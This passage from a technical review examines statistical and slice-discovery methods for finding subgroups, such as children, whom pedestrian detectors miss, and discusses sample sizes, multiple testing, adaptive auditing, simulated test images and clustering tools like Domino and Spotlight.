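Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate where this limit lies. For large groups, they use an ordinary confidence interval. For small ones, they start with a deliberately vague assumption about the rates, update it with the observed counts, and draw many plausible pairs of rates from the result. They then calculate the difference within each pair, discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences, and report a gap if the remaining range excludes zero.

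Their examples concern unfavourable decisions, but the same arithmetic applies to misses. When the overall rate of bad outcomes is 30%, a group of ten needs at least six before the test detects a disadvantage, and when the rate is 50%, it needs nine. At 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if every member has a bad outcome.

Roy and colleagues ran into the same limit with 12,000 artificial patients per disease. When they combined race with insurance status, the smallest of the 14 resulting groups averaged three patients who could count towards the detection rate. The formula gave a smallest detectable gap of 1.02, which is impossible because two rates can differ by at most 1. For income combined with race, it gave 2.98.

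*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes scoring a group by only the part of its gap that lies beyond the margin of error. If the interval runs from 4 to 20 points, the group scores 4; if it includes zero, the group scores 0. This prevents developers from retraining a model to correct noise. But a group of three children will nearly always score 0, just like a large group that the detector treats equally well. Averaged over many tiny groups, the score could make a detector look fair mainly because nobody had enough data on the people it fails. Auditors should list groups with too little data separately, as unresolved.

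A statistical model can estimate an empty cell by assuming that the effects of age, darkness and skin tone are additive, but it then cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when all three coincide.

### The price of a guarantee for a rare group

*Conformance as a Distribution* simulates a system that fails three times as often as permitted in a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases. An overall audit of 400 cases still passes this system with probability 0.849. Increasing the audit to 1,600 cases raises that probability to 1.000 after rounding, because the system's overall failure rate, 2.13%, is below the permitted 5%.

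In these audits, a system passes only if the upper end of a confidence interval for its failure rate is at most 5%. When the rule is applied to a subgroup alone, the audit needs 312 members of that subgroup to give a system with a true failure rate of 2% on the subgroup an 80% chance of passing. Finding that many by random sampling takes about 31,200 cases if the subgroup makes up 1% of cases, or 6,240 if it makes up 5%.

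Children were 2.9% of the people whose ages Li and colleagues labelled. At that rate, finding 312 children would require labelling about 10,600 pedestrians. Testers can avoid most of this labelling if they have an easy way to find images with children, such as filming near schools, although children near schools may not be typical.

Ruling out a failure takes more data than establishing a large one. Testers can detect a gap of 20 percentage points with about 50 children. They need 72 to bring the upper end of the confidence interval for the miss rate down to 5%, even if the detector misses none of them.

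### Searching many groups produces false discoveries

A tester who doesn't know which subgroup is at risk may check all of them. Suppose every pedestrian has six recorded properties with two values each, such as child or adult and day or night. Fixing one or more of these properties and leaving the rest open gives 728 possible subgroups. Even if the detector worked equally well for all of them, tests at the 5% level would flag about 36.

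Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that the chance exceeds 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100.

Ranking groups by their miss rates makes this worse, because small groups have the most extreme results. If 100 separate groups of 20 people each have a true miss rate of 24%, there is a 65% chance that the detector misses at least half the people in at least one group. That group would top the list of weaknesses, but its miss rate would probably fall back toward 24% in the next sample.

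The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the comparison of 44% with 24% then needs about 200 people per group instead of 85. A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. It calculates a p-value for each group, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no gap, and sorts the groups by p-value from smallest to largest. With 20 groups and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, the threshold is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the second, and so on in equal steps. The procedure flags the last group whose p-value is within its threshold and every group before it.

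Another safeguard is to search for weak subgroups in one part of the data and test them on another, so a group that looked weak by chance has to look weak again in new cases. *SubROC* (2025) does this for classifiers. It compares each candidate group with 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance from the second part, and corrects for the number of candidates. But a subgroup with 40 members may contribute only 20 to the test.

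Chung and colleagues use alpha-investing, a method that does not require knowing the number of tests in advance. It starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. They also require the difference to be both large and statistically significant. Among groups with equally simple descriptions, they test the largest first, and they leave combinations of properties until later. This order suits developers who want to fix the biggest problems, but it is about the worst possible one for darker-skinned children at night, because the allowance may run out before that group is tested.

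### Choosing cases as the results come in

Testers can use fewer labels by focusing on cases where the detector already seems weak. Ordinary significance tests are not valid for this approach, because they require the tester to fix the sample beforehand. Someone who checks the p-value after every case and stops when it falls below 0.05 will eventually report a failure even if the detector is sound.

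*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method based on betting. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system performs below a required level in some group. Each new labelled case multiplies the money by the probability of the outcome under the auditor's bet, divided by its probability at the required level. If the system meets the requirement in every group of the permitted size, the expected amount never rises above one, whichever cases the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%, so reaching 20 counts as evidence of a failure.

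Suppose a pedestrian detector is required to have a miss rate of at most 20%, and the auditor bets that its miss rate for children is 50%. Each missed child multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each detected child multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Seven misses among 14 children bring the money to 22.7 units, which is above the threshold of 20, so the audit can stop. If the true miss rate were 44%, the auditor would reach 20 units after about 21 children at the average growth rate.

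That calculation assumes the auditor bets on the right group from the start. Zhou and colleagues also tested an automated auditor that has to find the weak group. It turns each input into an embedding, trains a small set of networks to predict where the system fails, and retrains them after every label. It then picks cases from the region with the worst predicted performance. One experiment audited a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model's agreement with human annotators varied from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Without access to the category labels, the auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 labels.

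The experiments covered text and, in an appendix, photographs of birds. They looked for groups that make up at least 5% of cases, and children were rarer than that in the street images. In pedestrian detection, a missed person also has no predicted box for the auditor to select, so the auditor would have to choose whole images and have people label everyone in them.

A successful audit of this kind shows that some sufficiently large group falls below the requirement, but unlike a measured gap, it may not identify the group or estimate its miss rate. Whether a system passes depends on the auditor's skill, and in the experiments weaker auditors often passed systems with a planted failure. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading such a pass as proof of robustness.

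The method is also hard to classify as either kind of audit, because it counts errors in final outputs but uses embeddings to decide where to look for them. As with Domino, those embeddings need not come from the system under test.

### Counting by group during training

Developers can test a model's outputs by subgroup while it is still training. *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) adds subgroup results to TensorBoard, a program that developers use to follow training. Chen and Grant tried it on a YOLOX detector trained on BDD100K. The detector's mean average precision was 85.2% overall, but 94.8% for men by day and 59.3% for women at night. This gap was visible around the 20th pass through the training images. After they adjusted a fairness penalty and added targeted training images, the gap fell from 35 to 18 points and the overall score fell to 83.1%.

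This gives an early warning without inspecting activations. Calculating results for several groups took at most a tenth of a second per epoch. The main expense is the labels, which developers need before training starts.

The comparison changes both gender and lighting, so it cannot show how much of the 35 points is due to either. The age counts also conflict. Chen and Grant list 6,293 adults and 3,051 young people, while Li and colleagues count the same number of adults in BDD100K but only 190 children. Either one of the counts of young people is wrong, or the two use very different definitions.

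Checking many groups over 100 epochs also creates more chances for false alarms. If developers choose the model version with the smallest gap on these images, the gap will probably be larger on new ones, so they need a separate test set for the final measurement.

### Simulated and edited pedestrians

When real examples are scarce, testers can simulate more. *RESFL* (2025) uses 600 frames from the driving simulator CARLA for each type of weather, so rare conditions get as much data as common ones. The simulator also provides every pedestrian's location, so testers don't have to draw boxes by hand.

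Edited photographs also let testers compare two people in the same scene. Suppose an editing program makes two versions of each of 100 street scenes, one with an adult and one with a child in the same place. The detector misses both in 20 scenes, only the child in 15 and only the adult in 3. If testers treat the two sets of images as separate samples, the difference between 35 missed children and 23 missed adults has a p-value of about 0.06. But only the 18 scenes with different outcomes bear on the comparison. If age made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would have a probability of about 0.008.

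This gain depends on the edit changing only the person's age, and current tools don't guarantee that. *GeoBiaset* (2026), a test of whether models guess a photograph's location differently depending on who is in it, has 28 versions of each scene that vary race, gender and clothing. According to its captions, the composition and background may vary too, and its editing instructions specify a "pretty" person. *ReSAGE-PAR* (2026) generates pedestrians with chosen attributes, but the generator also varies their pose, background and lighting. That variety is useful in training data, but in a paired test it could create a gap or hide one.

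Image generators and editors sometimes fail to make the requested change. In the medical study *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025), images generated for darker skin types did not become progressively darker. A tester who trusted the requested labels might find no performance gap between groups only because their images looked alike. *SafetyPairs* (2025), which edits images to test safety filters, reports that editing models commonly make mistakes. It checks each edit first with an automatic question-answering model and then with people, so editing reduces the human work but doesn't eliminate it.

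Simulators give exact control, but their pedestrians look artificial and vary little. Pathiraja and colleagues note that almost all of CARLA's pedestrians show skin only on the face and hands, so their finding that skin tone made little difference is weak evidence about real streets. Large frame counts can also mislead, because ten thousand images of one simulated child give a precise miss rate for that child but are still a sample of one for children in general.

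In *UnrealEvent* (2026), a detector trained only on simulated event-camera recordings missed roughly 90% of pedestrians in real ones. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full images. The simulated pedestrians all came from a single body model, while the vehicles came from six. After further training on real data, the detector recovered much more of its performance on vehicles than on pedestrians. This experiment was about training, so it doesn't measure how misleading a simulated test would be, but the lack of variety would be just as much of a problem in testing.

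Researchers are trying to make generated pedestrians look more like real ones. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) inserts virtual pedestrians into real street scenes with the correct geometry, then adjusts their appearance. *BodyBridge* (2026) makes simulator images more realistic and measures how much they improve a detector when added to its training data. That improvement does not show that a subgroup gap measured on generated people matches the gap on real people. When an entire image is generated, nobody knows the correct answers for it, a problem that *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) addresses.

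Testers could use posture to check how realistic such tests are. They could generate images of people with their legs together and apart, run the same detectors at the same threshold as Khoshkdahan and colleagues, and compare the difference in miss rates with the 6.8 points that study measured on nearly 200,000 real pedestrians. If the generated images failed to reproduce that gap, there would be little reason to trust them for tests on darker-skinned children at night.

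### What people still have to supply

A training dashboard covers only the groups that someone has defined and marked in the images, and a simulator covers only the kinds of people that someone has modeled. If nobody thinks of a person kneeling to tie a shoe, neither will cover that group. An adaptive auditor could find such people without a name for the group, provided that its embeddings separate them from everyone else and that they are common enough. It would still need the correct answer for every image it selects, so a person would have to look for the pedestrians the detector missed.

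## How does clustering a representation turn up weak subgroups nobody named?

Slice discovery could find a group like people kneeling to tie a shoe if a network's representation places pictures of them close together. As *GH-ESD* (2025) notes, researchers have mostly tested slice discovery on classifiers, which give a whole image one label. The pedestrian examples below therefore assume cropped pictures of one person each.

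### What the search is looking for

Let S be 1 for images in a subgroup and 0 for all others, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. The subgroup is weak if

E[ℓ | S = 1] > E[ℓ | S = 0] + ε

E is the average over all images the model might be given, and ε is the smallest difference that matters. With this loss, the difference between the two averages is the miss-rate gap. Eyuboglu and colleagues write the condition in terms of accuracy and set ε at 10 percentage points.

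A slice discovery method receives the model and a set of images with correct answers, but not S. It returns several rules, each marking some of the images as a group. Eyuboglu and colleagues count a true subgroup as found if it makes up more than a chosen share of the images that a rule marks. A rule can therefore get a perfect score while capturing little of the subgroup, for example by marking five of 50 kneeling people and nobody else. Plumb and colleagues also require the groups to cover 80% of the subgroup in artificial images, or 50% in photographs.

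The inequality leaves out coherence, which the software has no direct way to check. It relies instead on similar images having similar embeddings.

### From images to a ranked list of clusters

An embedding typically has a few hundred dimensions. Many methods reduce that number before clustering, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. Domino, from Eyuboglu and colleagues, keeps 128 dimensions. PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, keeps two and adds the classifier's confidence as a third. Olesen and colleagues insert an extra layer with 128 outputs just before the classifier's final layer and train only that layer on the original task, so that the reduced embedding preserves what the classifier uses for its predictions.

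The next step is clustering, usually with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread. The algorithm calculates the probability that each image belongs to each cloud, refits the clouds using those probabilities, and repeats until little changes. Someone must choose the number of clouds, or use a formula that scores each option higher for a close fit and lower for extra clouds.

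PlaneSpot ranks clusters by multiplying each one's error rate by its number of errors, which favours large problems over small ones. Olesen and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). They resample each cluster many times to see how much its score varies, and pick as worst the cluster whose score is still high at the favourable end of that range. This makes it harder for a small cluster to rank worst by chance.

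Finally, someone has to work out what the images in a cluster share. Domino takes the cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average for the class, and ranks thousands of phrases by how closely their embeddings match the result. In tests on photographs with planted weaknesses, it ranked the right name or a synonym first for 35% of rare subgroups and in the top ten for 57%. Alblas and colleagues instead show GPT-5 mini ten images from each cluster and ask for five words. For a cluster of poor-quality video frames, none of the words referred to the poor quality.

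### How Domino brings the errors into the clustering

Ordinary clustering ignores whether the model was right, so it may put a weak group in the same cluster as similar images that the model handles well. Adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number seems an easy solution, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other dimensions drown it out. Domino instead looks for the clusters that maximise

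Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the images and the inner one over the clusters. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in cluster j, and the other terms give the probability of the image's embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ in that cluster. The exponent γ controls how much the label and prediction affect the clustering. At γ = 0 they have no effect, and the method becomes ordinary clustering of embeddings.

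Suppose the detector missed a child who could go in either of two clusters of equal size. The first contains only children, 20% of whom the detector missed. The second contains people of all ages, 80% of whom it missed. The child's embedding is 1,000 times more probable in the first cluster. With γ = 1, the miss multiplies the odds of the second cluster by only 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the child goes in the first. With γ = 10, it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, about a million, so the child goes in the second, with the other missed people.

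A high γ therefore produces clusters full of errors that may have little else in common, and a low γ produces clusters of similar images that the model may handle well. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a γ of 10, which is less extreme than it looks because a 128-dimensional embedding can easily be far more than 1,000 times as probable in one cluster as in another. They advise users to lower γ when the clusters seem incoherent and to raise it when they contain few errors.

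Domino fits 25 clusters, each of which starts out filled almost entirely with one combination of label and prediction, such as pedestrians the model missed. After fitting, it returns the clusters where predictions differ most from the correct labels.

### Spotlight searches the model's own last layer

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, don't divide up the whole representation. They look for one region at a time in the last hidden layer of the model under test. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

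kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

so an image at the centre μ has weight 1, and images far away have weight 0. The method moves the centre and adjusts the width, through τ, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. Without a further condition it would shrink to the single worst mistake, so the weights must add up to at least a chosen minimum. Once it has found a region, the method discounts the losses there and searches again.

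One of their tests used a network that guessed people's gender from photographs of faces. The first region the method found contained faces in profile, the second mostly young children, and the fourth Black faces in poor light. The method found the group of children without any age labels. The pictures with the highest losses, in contrast, were a mix of blurred, dark and partly hidden faces. The result is encouraging for an audit of pedestrian detectors, but the researchers judged coherence mainly by looking at the pictures, and on chest X-rays they were not convinced that the method was better than looking at the worst errors.

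They also compared Spotlight with ordinary Gaussian mixture clustering. On three of four datasets, Spotlight's first region had a higher average loss than any of the mixture clusters. The mixture method tended to split a bad region among several clusters. On the fourth dataset, two clusters had higher losses than Spotlight's first region but contained fewer cases.

### What the first large benchmark found about rare groups

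To measure how often slice discovery works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each consisted of a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one known weak subgroup. They planted these subgroups in three ways:

- In 202 settings, they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class.
- In 706, they selected the data so that the label was correlated with some other feature. A model that relies on the feature then fails where the two don't go together.
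- In 327, they gave some members of a subclass wrong labels.

Domino recovered the planted subgroup in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. More than half of the settings involved correlations and only 16% involved rare subgroups, so the overall figure is a poor measure of how well Domino finds rare groups. In an appendix, Eyuboglu and colleagues report that results were generally worst for rare subgroups, whichever embedding they used. They attribute this to the small number of examples.

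Domino improved on its predecessors. The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a cluster that belong to the planted subgroup. On photographs with rare or mislabelled subgroups, Domino averaged 0.64, about twice the next best method's score. On correlations, however, it scored lower than a crude baseline that sorts images by correct label and prediction, without clustering.

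The benchmark may underrate the methods, because a trained model can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. To check, the researchers also simulated models whose errors outside the planted subgroup were random, and the methods often did better on these. But the simulated models were also much less accurate inside the subgroup than outside it, which made the subgroup easier to find.

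### The tested model's own layers or a borrowed embedding?

Auditing a detector's inner layers is worthwhile only if those layers separate the weak group from everyone else. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this by running the same clustering method on different embeddings. With photographs and trained models, the classifier's own last-layer activations gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 percentage points lower than CLIP embeddings did. BiT, a general-purpose network trained without captions, did as well as CLIP, so the advantage didn't come from language. Both networks probably did better because they had learned to distinguish many more kinds of things than the classifier had.

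The difference was much smaller for correlations. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model that relies on a feature will probably record it in its activations. A model that has seen few kneeling people may never have learned to tell kneeling from standing, in which case its activations would be a poor place to look for the group. Children make up about 3% of labelled pedestrians, so they are closer to the rare-subgroup case.

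Plumb and colleagues' results were more mixed. On artificial images of simple shapes, Spotlight found 79% of the planted weaknesses using the model's own layer, while Domino found 64% using CLIP. On photographs from COCO, a large public collection, Spotlight found only 14% and Domino 38%, even though the researchers had relaxed the criteria. Further tests suggested that CLIP partly explained why Domino did better on the photographs but not on the shapes, and the researchers suspect that CLIP is better suited to photographs.

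### Later methods and retests

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure a group's coherence without knowing the true subgroups. They link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. A group's compactness is the average number of each member's ten neighbours that are also in the group, so the maximum score is 10. Very small groups can't score high, because a member of a group of five can have at most four neighbours in it.

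Their method gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of image i's neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness, with λ setting the balance. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the group.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 886 settings from the Domino benchmark, all of which use photographs. The table shows their results beside the discovery rates that Plumb and colleagues measured. All figures are percentages, but the two measures are not comparable.

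| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, COCO photographs | Precision-at-10, rare | Precision-at-10, correlation | Precision-at-10, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79 | 14 | 28.7 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 64 | 38 | 52.5 | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 48 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 29.4 |
| Manifold compactness | – | – | 61.1 | 47.4 | 60.6 |

The new method has the highest precision for all three kinds of weakness. But it and Domino both did better on rare subgroups than on correlations, the reverse of what Eyuboglu and colleagues reported. Yu and colleagues left out the medical data and kept only the worst subgroup in each setting, which may explain part of the difference. They also tested the two kinds of weakness on different kinds of picture. All the correlations came from photographs of celebrities' faces, while the rare subgroups were subclasses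 in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into object categories. CLIP may separate two kinds of object more easily than two kinds of face. These results don't show that rarity is no longer a problem, and none of the 118 rare settings involve pedestrians.

PlaneSpot was the best method in one study and the worst in the other. Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings in their main experiments, while PlaneSpot normally uses the tested model's own. That difference in embeddings could explain some of the change in ranking. Across the field, methods tend to win comparisons run by the researchers who designed them, as Domino, PlaneSpot and manifold compactness did.

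The same is true of the newest comparison. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) retested older methods on four datasets with known weaknesses and found that Spotlight and simple clustering did poorly on all of them. Their own method did best overall, but it works only on models that first predict a list of named concepts and then base their answer on those concepts. Someone usually has to supply the concepts. For one dataset of bird photographs, people had annotated 112 body features as well as the backgrounds. A tester who already had annotations this detailed for pedestrians could test many subgroups directly.

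### What happens to a subgroup of 1%

Suppose 50 of 5,000 pedestrians, or 1%, are children, and the detector misses 44% of the children and 24% of everyone else. If a method sorts the pedestrians into 25 equal clusters, each has 200 members. Even if all 50 children end up in the same cluster, they share it with 150 other people. The detector misses 22 of the children and 36 of the others, so the cluster's miss rate is 58 out of 200, or 29%. That is 5 percentage points above the rate for everyone else, while the children's own rate is 20 points above it.

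If the rest of a cluster is typical, the measured gap equals the true gap times the subgroup's share of the cluster. If the embedding splits the children evenly between two clusters, each has a miss rate of 26.5%.

A cluster with a miss rate of 29% wouldn't stand out, because there is about a three in four chance that at least one of the 24 clusters without children reaches 29% by luck. A tester who looked only at the top of the list could easily see one of those clusters first. The clustering dilutes the evidence in the data, since 50 children are about enough for an ordinary test to detect this gap if someone has labelled them as children.

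Smaller clusters would help if the embedding separated children cleanly. With 100 clusters of 50, one cluster could hold all the children and nobody else, with a miss rate of 44%. There would be about a 14% chance that any of the other 99 had a miss rate that high. But the tester would have four times as many clusters to inspect, and the method would split larger weak groups across several clusters.

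Other methods have a similar difficulty. d'Eon and colleagues tried region sizes from 0.1% of the data upward and found that the smallest regions showed no common theme, so they recommend a minimum of 2% for images. In the example, that minimum is 100 people, so the 50 children can account for at most half of the weight. Yu and colleagues set the group size at 1% for datasets of 5,000 or more, which happens to match the 50 children exactly, and at 5% for smaller datasets. With 4,000 pedestrians, the group would have 200 members, of whom at most 40 could be children.

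Real clusters vary in size, and a distinctive rare group may get one to itself. But Konforti and colleagues found that dilution can be severe. In one of their datasets, most land birds appear on land backgrounds and most waterbirds on water, and the weak groups are the birds on the unusual background. With an ordinary network, the weak groups made up about half of the ten most typical images in Domino's best-matching clusters, but only 5% of the clusters as a whole. If the model's error rate on the other 95% were typical, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 1 point. The ten images can therefore help a person guess what the group is, but the cluster's error rate gives almost no indication of how badly the model performs on it.

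Clustering that takes errors into account can also overstate a weakness. With a high γ, Domino might put the 22 missed children in one cluster and the 28 detected children in another. The first cluster would then have a miss rate of 100%, although the detector misses 44% of children. The miss rate reported for the same weakness could be 29% or 100%, depending on the method and its settings.

### How much the settings change the answer

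Yu and colleagues tested different settings of their method on a model that predicts whether someone is blond, using photographs of blond people. The model classified 76% of these people correctly. When they asked for a group of 1% of the images, its accuracy on the group was 19%. Accuracy was 34% for a group of 5% and 68% for a group of 30%. Changing λ from 0.8 to 3 raised accuracy on the group from 18% to 45%, and linking each image to 15 neighbours instead of five raised it from 20% to 42%. Switching between three general-purpose embeddings mattered less, with accuracies between 29% and 34%.

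These numbers are all correct, because each describes a different set of people. A report that "the weakest group has an accuracy of 19%" means little unless it also gives the group size the tester requested.

Testers can't easily find the best settings for these methods. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on artificial examples with known weaknesses, but nobody has a full list of a real detector's weaknesses to tune on. Two settings of Spotlight did almost equally well on average, but which weaknesses each one found depended on how specific the weaknesses were. The methods also found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a model had several, often because they merged two into one cluster. All the methods did worse on the more specific weaknesses in photographs, and such weaknesses usually affect fewer images.

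Results also vary with the random seed. Konforti and colleagues ran each method with five seeds. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the share of Domino's best-matching clusters that belonged to the weak groups averaged 14%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. On photographs of cats and dogs, it averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. A tester should therefore run the search several times and distrust a group that appears only once.

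Some clustering algorithms determine the number of clusters from the data and leave unusual images out. Alblas and colleagues used one on 887 pictures of dogs, and it left 53% of them in no cluster. The weakest of its nine clusters contained 14 pictures, four of them misclassified, giving an accuracy of 71% against 90% overall. A cluster of this size with average accuracy would have at least four errors about 4% of the time. Since this cluster was the worst of nine, its errors are weak evidence that the model does worse on such pictures. *VISLIX* (2025), which clusters the errors of object detectors, also excludes isolated failures as noise, so it may miss a rare group with only a few errors.

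Clusters of driving footage may also reflect which recording the images came from. When Alblas and colleagues clustered vehicles from three videos, the clusters largely followed the videos. The weakest cluster, with 44% accuracy, came almost entirely from one video, on which the classifier was known to be 45% accurate, so grouping the images by file name would have given the same information. With recordings from a test car, clustering could similarly group images by drive or street, and pedestrians who appear in many frames could form their own clusters.

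### Explaining a known gap in medical images

Some of the most useful work with slice discovery has examined performance gaps that people already knew about. Classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays perform differently for men and women, even when the training data contain equal numbers of each. Earlier researchers had ruled out breast shadows as the cause. Olesen and colleagues clustered the X-rays by their representations in the classifier's last hidden layer, treating ill and healthy patients separately, and compared the clusters where the classifier performed best and worst.

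The clusters differed in how many images showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Earlier work had shown that classifiers use the drain as a shortcut. Olesen and colleagues confirmed that their classifier was more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had one. In one dataset, 23% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, but only 15% of the women. When the researchers balanced the test images so that drains were equally common in men and women, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. This test makes persuasive their conclusion that the shortcut causes a large part of the gap, although the clusters also differed in other illnesses and some of the drain labels came from non-experts.

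For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the clusters suggested a previously unknown shortcut. The researchers labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters, separately for patients with and without the condition. Among patients without it, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the images from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. This pattern fits a classifier that treats cables as a sign of illness, but Olesen and colleagues did not repeat the balancing test for cables.

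Clustering can reduce human effort, as it did with the 400 labels for cables, because nobody had to search every X-ray for every object that might matter. Both findings concern correlations, the kind of weakness for which Eyuboglu and colleagues found a model's own activations competitive with those from another model.

Yu and colleagues tested whether such findings help fix a model. In chest X-rays from the same public collection, their method found a weak group among ill patients that contained only frontal views, and one among healthy patients that contained only side views. Adding images of these kinds to the training data raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 70%, while adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 50%.

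### What the tester still has to label

Slice discovery works without group labels but still requires correct answers, so people must mark all 5,000 pedestrians in the example before the search can begin. It therefore cannot give an early warning on unlabelled footage.

Looking at ten pictures from each of 25 clusters adds only 250 pictures to the tester's work. Confirming a suspicion takes more work. If the tester guesses that a cluster is about children, a fair check needs new children, and when children make up 1% of pedestrians, finding 50 means looking through about 5,000 new people. Searching with CLIP would be quicker, but it would favour children whose pictures CLIP scores as typical and might leave out the ones the detector misses.

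The method therefore offers little for children, because testers already know to check them and can do so with fewer examples. It is more useful for a group like people kneeling, if the group is common enough to form a cluster and the embedding separates it from the rest. Both d'Eon and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tools could give users a false sense of security. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise also running standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

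## Does slice discovery work on object detectors?

Unlike a classifier, which typically gives each image one label, a detector might find most of the dozen people in a street scene and miss a few. Before applying slice discovery, testers have to decide what counts as one case and which numbers should represent a person the detector missed.

### What stands for a missed person?

The simplest choice is to treat the whole image as one case and call it an error if any box in it is wrong. This hides most differences between groups. Suppose every image shows ten people, and the detector misses each adult with probability 24% and each child with probability 44%. An image of ten adults then contains at least one miss 93.6% of the time. Replacing one adult with a child raises this to 95.3%. The 20-point gap between children and adults shrinks to 1.7 points between images with and without a child.

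*GH-ESD*, a study from Apple, tested this in a small experiment by searching for faces that a detector had missed and that were partly hidden by objects. Eight of the method's ten top-ranked cases were correct when it analyzed each face separately, compared with six when it analyzed whole images.

The alternative is to treat each person as a case. If the detector found the person, testers can read the activations that produced the box. If it missed the person, there is no detector box, so they have to read the activations inside the box a human annotator drew.

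The auditor still has to choose which part of the model's internal representation to examine for each pedestrian. The last stage of ResNet-50 has one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, so a child whose box measures 20 by 50 pixels covers less than two positions, and the values there also reflect the pavement and anyone standing nearby. An earlier stage follows the child's outline more closely but carries less information about what the object is. Detectors like DETR output a fixed number of predictions that aren't tied to fixed places in the image, so it is unclear which of them should have found the child.

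### Clustering regions instead of images

*VISLIX*, a tool from Bosch and two American universities, avoids these choices by using another model's embeddings. For every detection and every miss, it crops the box and a region twice its size, because the surroundings may explain an error. BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text, turns both crops into embeddings, and VISLIX joins them. It then clusters only the errors, without separating misses from false alarms.

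To calculate a cluster's error rate, the tool adds correct detections that lie close to the errors. A detection qualifies if its distance to the nearest error is smaller than the average distance between neighbouring errors in the cluster. If a cluster holds 20 missed infants, the miss rate is 50% when 20 correctly detected infants lie within that distance and 80% when only five do. Errors that happen to be packed tightly produce a short distance, which tends to exclude correct detections and raise the miss rate.

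The researchers trained four detectors on PASCAL, a collection of everyday photographs, and asked six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance to look for weaknesses in them. The person detector found 3,217 people in the validation images, missed 808 and raised 2,066 false alarms. The tool returned 24 clusters of these errors. Three of the experts examined them and saved eight groups, which included infants, people inside vehicles and people in boats.

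Finding the infants is encouraging, since nobody had labelled anyone's age. But the cluster mixes misses with false alarms, so it doesn't establish a gap in miss rates. One of the misses shown is a baby under a blanket in a crib, which is a different problem from detecting a child crossing a road.

The clustering also missed a group of people with horses, which one expert found by noticing a dense patch of errors that belonged to no cluster and selecting it by hand. Only 32% of the detector's boxes in that group were correct.

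The experts liked the tool, but the study had no control group, so we don't know whether they would have found the same weaknesses by browsing the errors for half an hour. There is better evidence that the groups were useful for improving the detector. Further training on images similar to the eight saved groups raised its mean average precision from 75.4% to 78.8%, while further training on the original images lowered it to 72.7%.

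The explanations for each cluster, written by two language models, are less dependable. According to one explanation, the detector mistook a baby girl sleeping on a bed for a person. A baby is a person, so the false alarm was presumably a badly placed box. The researchers marked the explanations they considered clearly incorrect, but not this one. The language models also failed to recognise when objects were simply small. They attributed one cluster of tiny chairs to confusion with fabric, spheres and wigs, and giving them the share of the image each box filled didn't help. This is a serious drawback for pedestrian detection, because small size is the leading explanation for why detectors miss children.

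### Searching combinations of tags

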